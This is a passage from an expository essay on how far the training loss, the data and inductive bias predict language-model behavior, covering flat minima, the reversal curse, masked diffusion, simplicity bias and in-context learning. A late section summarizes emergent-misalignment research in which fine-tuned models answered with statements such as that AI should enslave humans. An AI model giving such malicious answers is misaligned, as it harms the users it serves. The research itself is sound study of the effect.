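3. The parameters therefore jitter around the set of minimizers, and the jitter gradually moves them along it toward a lower trace.

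In the limit of very small steps, the drift follows

dθ/dt = −¼ ∇Tr[∇²L(θ)],

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the population loss, and the gradient is taken only along the set of minimizers. The proof assumes that training begins at an exact minimizer, uses fresh text at every step, and has a smooth, connected set of minimizers to move along. It applies to plain SGD, while the experiments used AdamW, a different optimizer.

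The measurements fit the explanation. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the adversarial one. The trace also fell during the extra training. Across model sizes, it fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. These are only correlations, because none of the comparisons changed flatness while holding everything else constant. The researchers proved a direct link in a simplified bracket task, where the flattest solution counts the brackets and other solutions memorize.

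A general link is harder to defend because flatness depends on how a model's parameters are arranged as well as on what it computes. Suppose a model outputs u × v and has a target of 1. Its output is the same with u = 1, v = 1 as with u = 10, v = 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the trace of its Hessian at these points is u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

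Later evidence is also mixed. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested image and language classifiers using sharpness measures that correct for some of these rearrangements. Flatter solutions did not reliably perform better on new data, and sharper ones sometimes did better on data unlike the training data.

### Identical models that respond differently to fine-tuning

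The same two-parameter model shows how two versions that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. Suppose we change the target from 1 to 2 and take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate (step size) of 0.01. The version with equal parameters moves from 1 to 1.02, while the other moves from 1 to 2.00 and has learned the new task. With a learning rate of 0.1, the equal version reaches 1.21 and the other overshoots to 11.01. No test of their outputs before this extra training could have distinguished them, because they agreed on every input.

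Reizinger and colleagues give this as their third case against relying on the loss. Two sets of parameters can define the same language model, yet one may take much more data to fine-tune than the other. This argument is stronger than the one about prompts outside the support, because it applies even if two models agree on those prompts too.

They support it with Liu and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. A larger Transformer can compute the same function as a smaller one, for example by containing copies of its parameters. Training the larger network could have produced such a copy, but it produced a flatter solution that was about 10 percentage points more accurate on the new task. Reizinger and colleagues describe this as the difference after fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues measured it by linear probing, which leaves the network's own parameters unchanged. The figure therefore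 shows that the representations were not equally useful, and is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

The general point doesn't depend on that experiment, because gradient descent acts on parameters rather than functions. Since developers fine-tune most chatbots after pretraining, even knowing a pretrained model's outputs perfectly might not be enough to predict how the finished chatbot behaves. We would need evidence from large language models to know how big the effect usually is.

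### When equal predictions require similar representations

Some mathematical results limit how much models with equal predictions can differ internally. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that Roeder and others had proved in earlier forms. It covers models that, like standard language models, score each possible token by taking the dot product of a representation of the context and a vector for that token, then apply the softmax. If two such models have representations with the same number of dimensions and give identical probabilities for every context and token, their representations must match up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. If one model's representations are stretched, its token vectors must shrink to keep the dot products the same.

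The theorem also needs a diversity condition, which requires the representations and the token vectors to each vary in every available dimension. Language models can easily meet this condition for tokens. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. *All or None* (2024) applies the same approach to linear properties of next-token predictors, such as a consistent direction that separates singular from plural words. Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have such a property or none do.

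These results are a good reply to the claim that equal predictions give no information about internals. But they concern only the final representation, not the steps leading to it, so they don't settle disputes like the one over the Clock and Pizza algorithms. They also assume identical probabilities on every context, while training constrains probabilities only on contexts in the support of the training distribution.

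Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Suppose two image classifiers correctly label a picture "dog" with almost complete certainty. One gives "cat" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other reverses them. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.000007 nats. But a representation that puts this picture closer to cats differs from one that puts it closer to trucks. Nielsen and colleagues bring the divergence as close to zero as they like by making the predictions more certain, while the representations stay fixed and no linear transformation connects them.

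This helps explain how Liu and colleagues' models could have almost the same loss but differ in how useful their representations were. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. They propose a different distance between models, based on log-probabilities, that gives unlikely labels much more weight. They prove that models close by this measure must have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

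Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola make a broader claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They propose that as models become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if some models learn from images and others from text. When they compared which examples different models represent as near neighbors, more capable models tended to agree more.

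Unlike the theorem, this hypothesis describes a trend and does not require identical outputs. It assumes that the models' data reflect the same underlying world, and that more capacity and more varied tasks leave fewer workable solutions. Images and text carry different information, which limits how closely their representations can match. The measured agreement between vision and language models was also far from complete, so it is better evidence for a trend toward similarity than for a single end point.

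## The objection that the data, not the loss, set the problem

According to the Platonic hypothesis, models become alike partly because their data reflect the same world. Some critics of teleological analysis also emphasize the data. They point out that cross-entropy can score predictions of any text, and that a model minimizing it reproduces that text's probabilities. On this view, we know little about a model trained to predict the next token until we know what text it was trained on.

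### A corpus of flawless calculations

Suppose developers train a network only on correct multiplications, such as "351 × 373 = 130923". Only one continuation is correct after the equals sign, so the entropy there is zero. The population minimizer gives each correct digit a probability of 1, so it correctly answers every problem in the support of the training distribution. If the answers in the corpus were random digits instead, the minimizer of the same loss would give each digit a probability of 10%.

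Real text lies in between. If a tenth of the answers to each problem are wrong, the minimizer gives the wrong answers a total probability of 10%. It then gets 10% of its answers wrong under plain random sampling, but none under greedy decoding.

The argument refutes the claim that a next-token predictor must be bad at arithmetic because it only predicts tokens, but it doesn't prove that training would produce a good calculator. Problems longer than any in the corpus are outside the support of the training distribution, so the loss doesn't determine how the model answers them. Gradient descent may also fail to find the minimizer, as it did on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzles, where the training answers were also all correct.

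### How much the method's defenders accept

McCoy and colleagues already count the training distribution as part of the problem, so this objection mostly applies to shorter arguments that leave the distribution out. They focused on autoregression because it is central to current language models, but they expect other ways of modeling text to produce similar effects.

The Bayesian derivation in "Embers of Autoregression" depends on the corpus through the prior, so its predictions can change with the corpus even when the loss stays the same. If a corpus used every number equally often, the prior would not favor round numbers, and the derivation would no longer predict that models count to 30 more accurately than to 29. If puzzle forums had settled on rot-12 instead of rot-13, it would predict higher accuracy on rot-12.

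### The same loss on different data

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues studied how data affect in-context learning. They gave networks several labeled images, followed by a new image to label. A network can label the new image from those examples or from labels stored in its parameters.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, summarize what Chan and colleagues found. In-context learning increased, and reliance on stored labels fell, when:

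- similar items appeared in clusters, a property called burstiness;
- images in the same class varied more;
- the membership of the classes changed.

Only one change, a Zipfian distribution of labels, gave high performance on both kinds of learning. In such a distribution a few labels are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural language. But the data were not sufficient by themselves, because the recurrent networks that Chan and colleagues tested did not learn in context from them.

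Aoyama and colleagues looked for similar causes in language models by studying induction heads, which are parts of a Transformer's attention that copy earlier patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. Some researchers credit these heads with much of in-context learning, while others have found that different heads contribute more when a prompt contains solved examples.

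The researchers first trained small Transformers on a billion tokens of web text with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). Induction heads appeared abruptly, after a number of updates that follows this formula:

updates ≈ 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per update, it gives about 780 updates, but these contain 407 million tokens. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

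Batch size and context size are training settings, so this result isn't evidence about the text. The researchers therefore kept both fixed and changed how many sequences contained a repeated word pair. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but did not make them appear earlier. When only 30% of sequences had a repeated pair, none formed.

Next, they generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a repeated token has the same successor as before. They trained 60 models with different combinations and fitted a boundary where the predicted strength of the heads is half its maximum:

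reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The required reliability is about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. The total number of repeated pairs therefore doesn't determine whether induction heads form. They formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

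Someone reasoning from the training objective could have predicted the direction of this result, but they would have needed to know the statistics of the text as well as the loss. Copying lowers the loss when a repeated token is reliably followed by the same token as before, and helps much less when this happens only a tenth of the time.

A third set of experiments is harder to explain this way. The researchers built artificial languages in which the current token had no influence on the next one, then added repeated pairs. By their main measure, no induction heads formed, even when the pairs' frequency and reliability were both 90%. Copying would presumably have lowered the loss here too. Other measures detected some copying in these models, so the failure may have been partial.

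### Facts that models learn in one direction

The reversal curse is the best-known case where researchers blame the loss itself. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named it in 2023, after finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail on "B is A". A model that learns "Alice's child is Bob" may be unable to name Bob's parent. The problem concerns facts stored in the parameters; strong models can usually reverse a fact given in the prompt.

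Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to the order in which a model predicts tokens. The probability of a text with two parts can be written in two ways:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂)

Left-to-right training uses only the product p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁). A perfect model of that product is enough to calculate p(x₁ | x₂) with Bayes' rule, but the loss doesn't require the network to give this answer when a prompt starts with x₂. If x₂ never comes first in the corpus, such a prompt is outside the support of the training data. The reversal curse is therefore a case of underdetermination, and it depends on the data as well as the loss, because a corpus with both orders would train both predictions.

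To test the effect of the loss, Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on invented key-value pairs and some example questions, then asked them new questions in both directions. Some networks learned by masking, which hides random tokens for the network to restore from the text on both sides. Fixed-rate masking always hides the same share of tokens, while uniform-rate masking varies the share from almost none to almost all.

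| Training | Finding the value from the key | Finding the key from the value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, also on reversed text | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate masking | 21% | 22% |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the text token by token did not help, because it also scrambled keys and values that were several tokens long. Reversing the order of whole keys and values solved the task. The main experiments used a different architecture for each kind of training, but using one architecture for all of them gave consistent results. Uniform-rate masking also solved a version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle on which next-token training scored 50%, the same as guessing.

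The advantage was much smaller on natural text. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a small network trained with uniform-rate masking answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for next-token training. It did worse on forward questions, answering 11% correctly compared with 14%. Kitouni and colleagues note that predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder to learn.

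Masked diffusion language models apply uniform-rate masking on a large scale and generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with three next-token models. They fine-tuned each model on facts in one direction and tested it in both. These are the results on T-REx, a collection of facts about named entities:

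| Model | Type | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-token | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next-token | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next-token | 100% | 0% |

The models also differ in their pretraining data and attention, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Dream's developers started from a next-token model, which may explain why it does worse than LLaDA in the reverse direction.

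### Why masking does not fully explain the difference

Jeon and colleagues argue that masked training doesn't solve the problem by teaching both directions. Masking the first word of "A is B" trains the network to predict A when B is on its right. In the reversed question, "B is [blank]", B is on the left. The masked loss doesn't cover this arrangement, so something else must let the network use what it learned to answer the reversed question.

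They explain the transfer with a one-layer network. The contribution of B to the score for A is the product of two numbers:

contribution = attention to B × stored link from B to A

Training a network to predict A in "[blank] is B" strengthens its stored link from B to A. In networks with relative position encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, position affects attention but not the link. The reversed question can therefore use the same link, as long as B still gets enough attention. Next-token training on "A is B" doesn't update this link, because B is never in the context when the network predicts A.

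To test this, the researchers changed only how the masked network represents position. They trained it on sequences of 10 tokens in which the answer always came before the clue:

| Position encoding | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (a learned vector for each position) | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE (relative, rotates the vectors that attention compares) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi (relative, adjusts attention by distance) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

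With the same loss and data, reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% across architectures. A next-token network of similar size scored 0% in reverse. Changing the position encoding does not seem to fix the failure in next-token training, since *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports it with relative position encodings and with none. In these small networks, the choice of loss made reversal possible, and the architecture determined how well it worked.

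Diffusion models also have trouble with reversed questions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B", followed by questions in the same direction. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time. Accuracy fell to 47% on "Who is B's child?" and 25% on "Whose parent is B?", which both reverse the direction. But accuracy was also only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the direction and changes the wording. Some of the apparent reversal failure must therefore be a more general difficulty with unfamiliar phrasing.

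### Changing the text instead of the loss

The strongest evidence that data matters is an experiment that removed most of the reversal curse without changing the loss. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) rewrote each training document as an exercise in which Llama had to write out the original from a prompt containing a copy with some tokens masked. Llama still learned by ordinary next-token prediction, with its usual left-to-right attention.

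Each fact gave an invented person's name, followed by a description. This table gives the scores for the reverse question, which asks for the name. The score is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Original sentences | With paraphrases in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, masked exercises | 94.9% | 99.6% |
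| LLaDA 8B, masked diffusion | 91.3% | 99.4% |

Paraphrases did not help the standard model because they kept the name before the description. In a separate test on recent Wikipedia articles, the standard model's backward score rose from 28% to 40% with paraphrases that kept the original order of information, and to 63% with paraphrases that changed it.

In a related method, *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaces random input tokens with other tokens but keeps the original next-token targets, which reduces the need for paraphrases. Frydenlund's networks similarly learned the path puzzle after he hid or replaced some of the answer tokens in their input.

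These results make the line between loss and data less clear. Masking changes which contexts the network sees and how often, but the loss at each masked position has the same formula. We can therefore describe masked training as a new loss on the same text, or as the same kind of loss on different contexts. A claim about "the next-token objective" is ambiguous unless it specifies both the per-token loss and the contexts.

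### What cross-entropy itself contributes

Whatever the order of the tokens, cross-entropy severely penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that occurs in the data. This is because minimizing cross-entropy minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the data distribution p. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the model's distribution q and mainly penalizes text that the model produces but the data rarely contain.

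Suppose a question has two good answers, each with a true probability of 49%, and two bad ones with 1% each. One model gives each answer 25%, while another gives 97% to one good answer and 1% to each of the rest.

| Model | Forward divergence (nats) | Reverse divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for every answer | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 97% for one good answer | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The forward divergence is lower for the first model, because the second almost rules out an answer that occurs half the time. The reverse divergence is lower for the second model, because it rarely gives a bad answer. A model that matched the true probabilities would have a divergence of zero in both directions, so the choice of direction matters only when a model doesn't match them. Trained models don't, and cross-entropy tends to make them spread probability too widely rather than leave out something that people write.

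Reward-based training, by contrast, can concentrate a model on a few good answers. It raises the average reward of the model's own outputs, and this average is highest when all the probability is on the answers with the highest reward. Leaving out another common answer costs nothing. Developers often limit this by subtracting β × KL(q ‖ p₀), where p₀ is the model before reward training and β sets the strength of the penalty. If r(x) is the reward for output x, the best q(x) is then proportional to

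p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

If p₀ gives A 70% and B 30% in some context, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the best model gives A 86% when β = 1 and 99.998% when β = 0.1. But p₀ is still in the formula, so the probabilities learned from web text can still affect the result, especially when the penalty is strong or the rewards are similar.

### Separating the loss from the corpus

Several claims about autoregression are better understood as claims about web text. Models do better on rot-13 than on rot-12, count more accurately to round numbers and give birthdays more accurately for famous people because the relevant text is more common. A masked model trained on the same text would probably show the same patterns. In-context learning doesn't require left-to-right training either. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient language model architectures, lists in-context learning among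 the abilities of LLaDA, which isn't trained left to right.

The failures on reversed facts and path puzzles are more plausibly due to left-to-right prediction, though changing the training text can prevent them too. Cross-entropy is why models tend to give some probability to everything people write, including their mistakes, but the corpus determines which mistakes those are.

To separate these causes, researchers could train the same architecture on every combination of several losses and several corpora. The losses might be left-to-right prediction, right-to-left prediction and uniform-rate masking. The corpora might be ordinary web text, the same text with the frequencies of rot-12 and rot-13 swapped, and a corpus that states every fact in both orders. Each combination would need several random seeds.

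If the gap between the ciphers comes from the corpus, swapping how often each cipher appears there should reverse the gap under every loss. If reversal failures come from the combination of a one-way loss and one-way text, they should disappear when either changes. A network trained from right to left on "A is B" should also fail in the opposite direction, finding A from B but not B from A.

The comparison would have to be fair to the models trained with each loss. A masked diffusion model's loss is only an upper limit on its negative log-likelihood, so researchers could not just match models at equal loss. Which models do better can also depend on whether researchers match the data or the computation. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that next-token models did better with little computation, but diffusion models overtook them when training repeated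 the same limited data many times.

Pan and colleagues' comparison is a small version of this experiment, limited to new facts added by fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues suggest testing whether other objectives produce the effects they found, but this would be expensive because the models would have to be good enough to solve some of the ciphers.

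## The case for adding inductive bias to the prediction

Jeon and colleagues' masked networks handled reversed facts differently only because they represented position differently. Reizinger and colleagues had already argued from similar cases that researchers need to study inductive bias as well as the loss and the data. On this view, adding the inductive bias often lets us predict behavior when the objective and the data are not enough.

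Bayes' rule gives a convenient way to write this down. If training could produce either solution F or solution G, then

odds of F over G after training = (how much better F fits the data than G) × (odds of F over G before training).

When F and G fit equally well, the first factor is 1, so the second factor, the inductive bias, determines which is more likely. Several researchers treat this calculation as a good approximation of gradient descent, though gradient descent doesn't literally carry it out.

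The inductive bias is the weak point of this position, because someone who specifies it after seeing the result of training can account for whichever solution training produced. The position is therefore worth defending only if researchers state the bias in advance or measure it separately.

### An exact result for a linear model

Thrampoulidis proves what the bias is for a simple model, a next-token predictor in which only the last layer learns. Each context has a fixed embedding, a list of d numbers that represents it. The model learns a vector of d numbers for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector and the context's embedding.

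As the loss approaches its lowest possible value, the difference between the scores of any two tokens that followed a context approaches the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies after that context. The scores of all other tokens fall without limit relative to these.

If d is larger than the number of distinct contexts, and no embedding is a combination of the others, infinitely many sets of token vectors can do this. The training contexts leave some directions unused, and changing a token's vector along an unused direction doesn't affect the loss.

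Suppose the only training context has the embedding (1, 0), and token A follows it 70% of the time, B 30% and C never. Only the first number in each token's vector affects the loss. A's must exceed B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and C's must be far below both. The loss doesn't constrain the second numbers, but they affect the scores in a new context with the embedding (0.5, 0.87). Depending on their values, the model could give almost all the probability there to any of the three tokens.

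Gradient descent removes much of this freedom, because each update moves a token's vector only along the embeddings of training contexts. If all the vectors start at zero, their second numbers stay at zero. Every score in the new context is then half the score in the old one, so A leads B by 0.42. After long training, the model gives A about 60%, B about 40% and C close to zero in the new context. In a context with the embedding (0, 1), the model gives each token a probability of one third.

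Thrampoulidis proves a general version. After k steps, the full set of token vectors is approximately

W* + c_k × W_max,

where c_k grows without limit. W* produces the correct log ratios between the tokens that did follow each context. W_max is the smallest set of vectors that gives equal scores to all the tokens that followed a context and scores at least 1 lower to the others. In the example, it contributes 1/3 to the scores of A and B and −2/3 to the score of C. For its size, it puts the widest possible gap between what occurred and what did not.

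The theorem holds for any initialization, but it describes only the direction that the parameters approach. Initial values along unused directions remain, and although they become negligible relative to the growing part, they could still change the 60/40 split in the example. Predicting behavior in a new context can therefore require knowing the initialization as well as the theorem.

The assumptions also exclude most of what happens in a real language model. Real networks learn their embeddings along with the last layer, and they have thousands of dimensions for billions of contexts. Having more dimensions than contexts is sufficient for the result but not necessary, since Thrampoulidis demonstrates it with three contexts in two dimensions. He expects random batches to lead in the same direction as full gradient descent, but leaves Adam, a more common optimizer for language models, as an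 open problem. He also argues that Liu and colleagues' theorem about flat minima relies on a result for regression, so it does not cover cross-entropy.

### Simplicity bias before training

Nobody has an equally exact result for nonlinear networks. The most popular proposal is simplicity bias, a tendency to find simple functions among those that fit the data. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that much of this bias exists before training starts.

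The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from vastly more settings than others, so randomly chosen parameters produce those functions far more often.

To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one accounted for about 1.1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

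The common functions were all simple, in the sense that the list of their 128 outputs compressed well. This agrees with a general bound on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, while a and b depend on the network. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound. The bound proves that any strong bias must favor simple functions, but not that a network is biased, so the experiment was necessary. A similar relation held in a larger image network, on 1,000 photographs.

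These networks are random. To connect them to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD picks almost uniformly among the parameter settings that fit the training data, so it is more likely to learn a function that more of those settings produce. On this assumption, they used the training data to calculate upper limits on test error, and these limits followed the true error across several architectures and data sets.

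In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2020), Chris Mingard and colleagues, including Valle Pérez and Louis, tested the assumption. They trained networks many times and counted how often each function resulted. Then they estimated how often random parameters that fit the same data would give that function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. They concluded that the map from parameters to functions explains most of why networks generalize at all, and that details such as the choice of optimizer matter less.

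### When the initial bias does not predict the result

The smaller difference can still be large in practice. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and varied only the scale of the initial random parameters.

With SGD at a low learning rate and 128 images per batch, every version learned at least 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread almost unchanged. With Adam, the spread was 4.3 percentage points. With well-tuned SGD, it disappeared, and accuracy was 94.2%.

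Das and colleagues conclude that the bias is a property of the whole training procedure. For plain SGD, they propose that the effect of the initial scale fades as the sum of the squared learning rates, divided by the batch size, grows. If so, a learning rate ten times as high should erase the effect in about a hundredth as many steps, which helps explain why training longer at a low rate did so little.

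This is compatible with a general preference for simple functions, since even 58.6% is far better than the 10% expected from guessing. But a prediction based only on random networks would have missed the whole difference between the runs. The experiments also used image classifiers, so the figures don't apply to language models.

Simplicity bias is also vague because complexity can be measured in different ways. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures and found that they correlate but do not always agree, so we don't yet know which one fits real data best. A tendency toward simplicity is also too imprecise to yield a specific number. It might explain why networks trained on strings of a's and b's sometimes followed Rule 1 on impossible prompts, but it is hard to see how anyone could have derived 43.7% from it.

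### Networks that miss their training optimum and do better

In some studies of in-context learning, researchers can calculate the optimum exactly and watch a network depart from it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on linear regression tasks, each with eight hidden weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples from one task, each with eight input numbers and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise. The network had to predict each output from the earlier examples, and the loss was squared error rather than cross-entropy.

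The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks and used only these in training. Two predictors serve as standards of comparison:

- The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is one of the M. It averages their weights, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples in the prompt.
- Ridge regression assumes that the weights come from a bell-shaped distribution over all possible values, so it can also handle new tasks.

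The memorizing predictor minimizes the population loss on the M tasks, but ridge regression is optimal for new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

Suppose, for example, that each task has a single weight, its slope, and that training included only the slopes 1 and −1. A new task has a slope of 0.4, and every example in the prompt happens to have an input of 1 and an output of 0.4. With the noise level used in the experiment, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 0.92 after one example and 1.00 after ten, because the extra examples raise the probability it assigns to the wrong slope, 1. Ridge regression estimates 0.32 after one example and 0.39 after ten.

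With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformers matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor, but their loss on the training tasks was higher than it could have been.

Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on additional examples of the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor, while above it the extra examples brought the network closer to ridge regression. A smaller Transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, lowered the threshold, and extra layers or wider embeddings raised it.

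Anyone who assumed that training reaches the minimizer would have underestimated how well these networks handle new tasks. Assuming that training favors simpler solutions gives a better prediction, since a table of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 weights and ridge regression needs no table. But simplicity alone wouldn't have predicted where the threshold lies, which Raventós and colleagues found by experiment.

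### A formula for memorizing and generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict when such a shift happens. They use Anderson's rational analysis, but include two limits on how networks learn. Networks make less and less use of additional data, and they favor simple solutions. For a network trained for N steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

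η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C, where C = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks than the generalizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. To estimate them, the researchers wrote each predictor as a program, added any stored data it needs, and measured the size of the smallest compressed file in bits. The network's output should then be a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on the memorizing predictor.

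The formula has three fitted parameters. Alpha sets how quickly the value of further training declines, beta sets how steeply the penalty grows with complexity, and gamma scales the effect of the loss. The researchers fitted them separately for each experimental setup, using the networks' outputs but not their internals. Removing any one of the three made the fit worse. Wider networks had a lower beta, so their penalty for complexity was smaller and they memorized more.

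In an invented example where α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and C is 10, η after 2,500 steps is 0.1 × 50 − 10, or −5, and memorizing has a weight of 0.7%. The weights are equal after 10,000 steps, and memorizing has a weight of 99.3% after 22,500. If C doubles, the weights become equal only after 40,000 steps. A network can therefore generalize at first and memorize later, even though the loss function and the data stay the same.

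The researchers tested the formula on three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Measure of fit | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression in context | R² | 0.97 |
| Labeling an item from the prompt or from memory | Agreement | 0.92 |
| Predicting draws of colored balls from an urn | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

These averages cover 72 setups with 11 training runs each. In every setup, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, then tested them on the other 20%, where the fit was also close. This is a real test, though easier than predicting a new setup without refitting.

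They also derived a prediction they had not fitted, that the time before a network switches to memorizing should grow faster than the number of tasks. The ball-drawing networks behaved this way, but the last two measured points did not lie on the predicted curve.

In three of the labeling setups, the compressed file sizes did not explain why networks memorized a few items so readily. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor by five in those setups, which restored the good fit. They acknowledge that this was a heuristic fix, but this sort of adjustment makes critics suspicious of added biases. The test also covered only sequences from the training tasks, and the formula can only choose between two predictors that the researchers had already identified.

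The two groups disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues suggest that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approached both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. They think most of these networks would eventually memorize, but that with enough tasks they might never do so in practice.

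### Fine-tuning on a narrow task with broad effects

The regression experiments compare two solutions that researchers can write down. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues describe a less tidy example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial language model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. On eight selected open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

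The training data fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a general one, "behave maliciously". Cross-entropy on the coding examples doesn't directly determine which lesson the model should apply to a question about philosophy.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this version produced almost none of the broad misalignment. The model learned to write the same code in both cases, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. A helpful assistant would also write flawed code for a security class, so the educational data no longer support the general lesson.

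The control does not explain why a model learns the general lesson when both lessons fit the training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025). They fine-tuned a smaller open model on bad medical advice, which also made it misaligned on other subjects. When they added a KL divergence penalty for changing its answers on other subjects, the model gave bad advice only on medicine, which shows that it could learn the narrow lesson.

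They then compared the narrow and general solutions in two ways:

- **Efficiency** is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model. They scaled both solutions to the same sizes, and the general one reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
- **Stability** is how well a solution withstands disturbance. They added random noise to both, and the loss of the narrow one rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted back toward the general one.

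The efficiency result resembles the theorem about the linear model, where gradient descent approaches the smallest parameters that achieve a given gap in scores. The stability result is related to flat minima. In both cases, the bias comes partly from pretraining because the model, unlike a randomly initialized network, already had a representation of general misalignment that a small change could strengthen.

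Turner, Soligo and colleagues made these measurements after the broad misalignment was known, and on the kind of data that produced it, so they have a plausible explanation but not a successful forecast. To test the explanation as a forecast, someone could measure efficiency and stability for several new data sets, predict which would have broad effects, and only then fine-tune models on them without a penalty.

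### Measuring bias through new tasks

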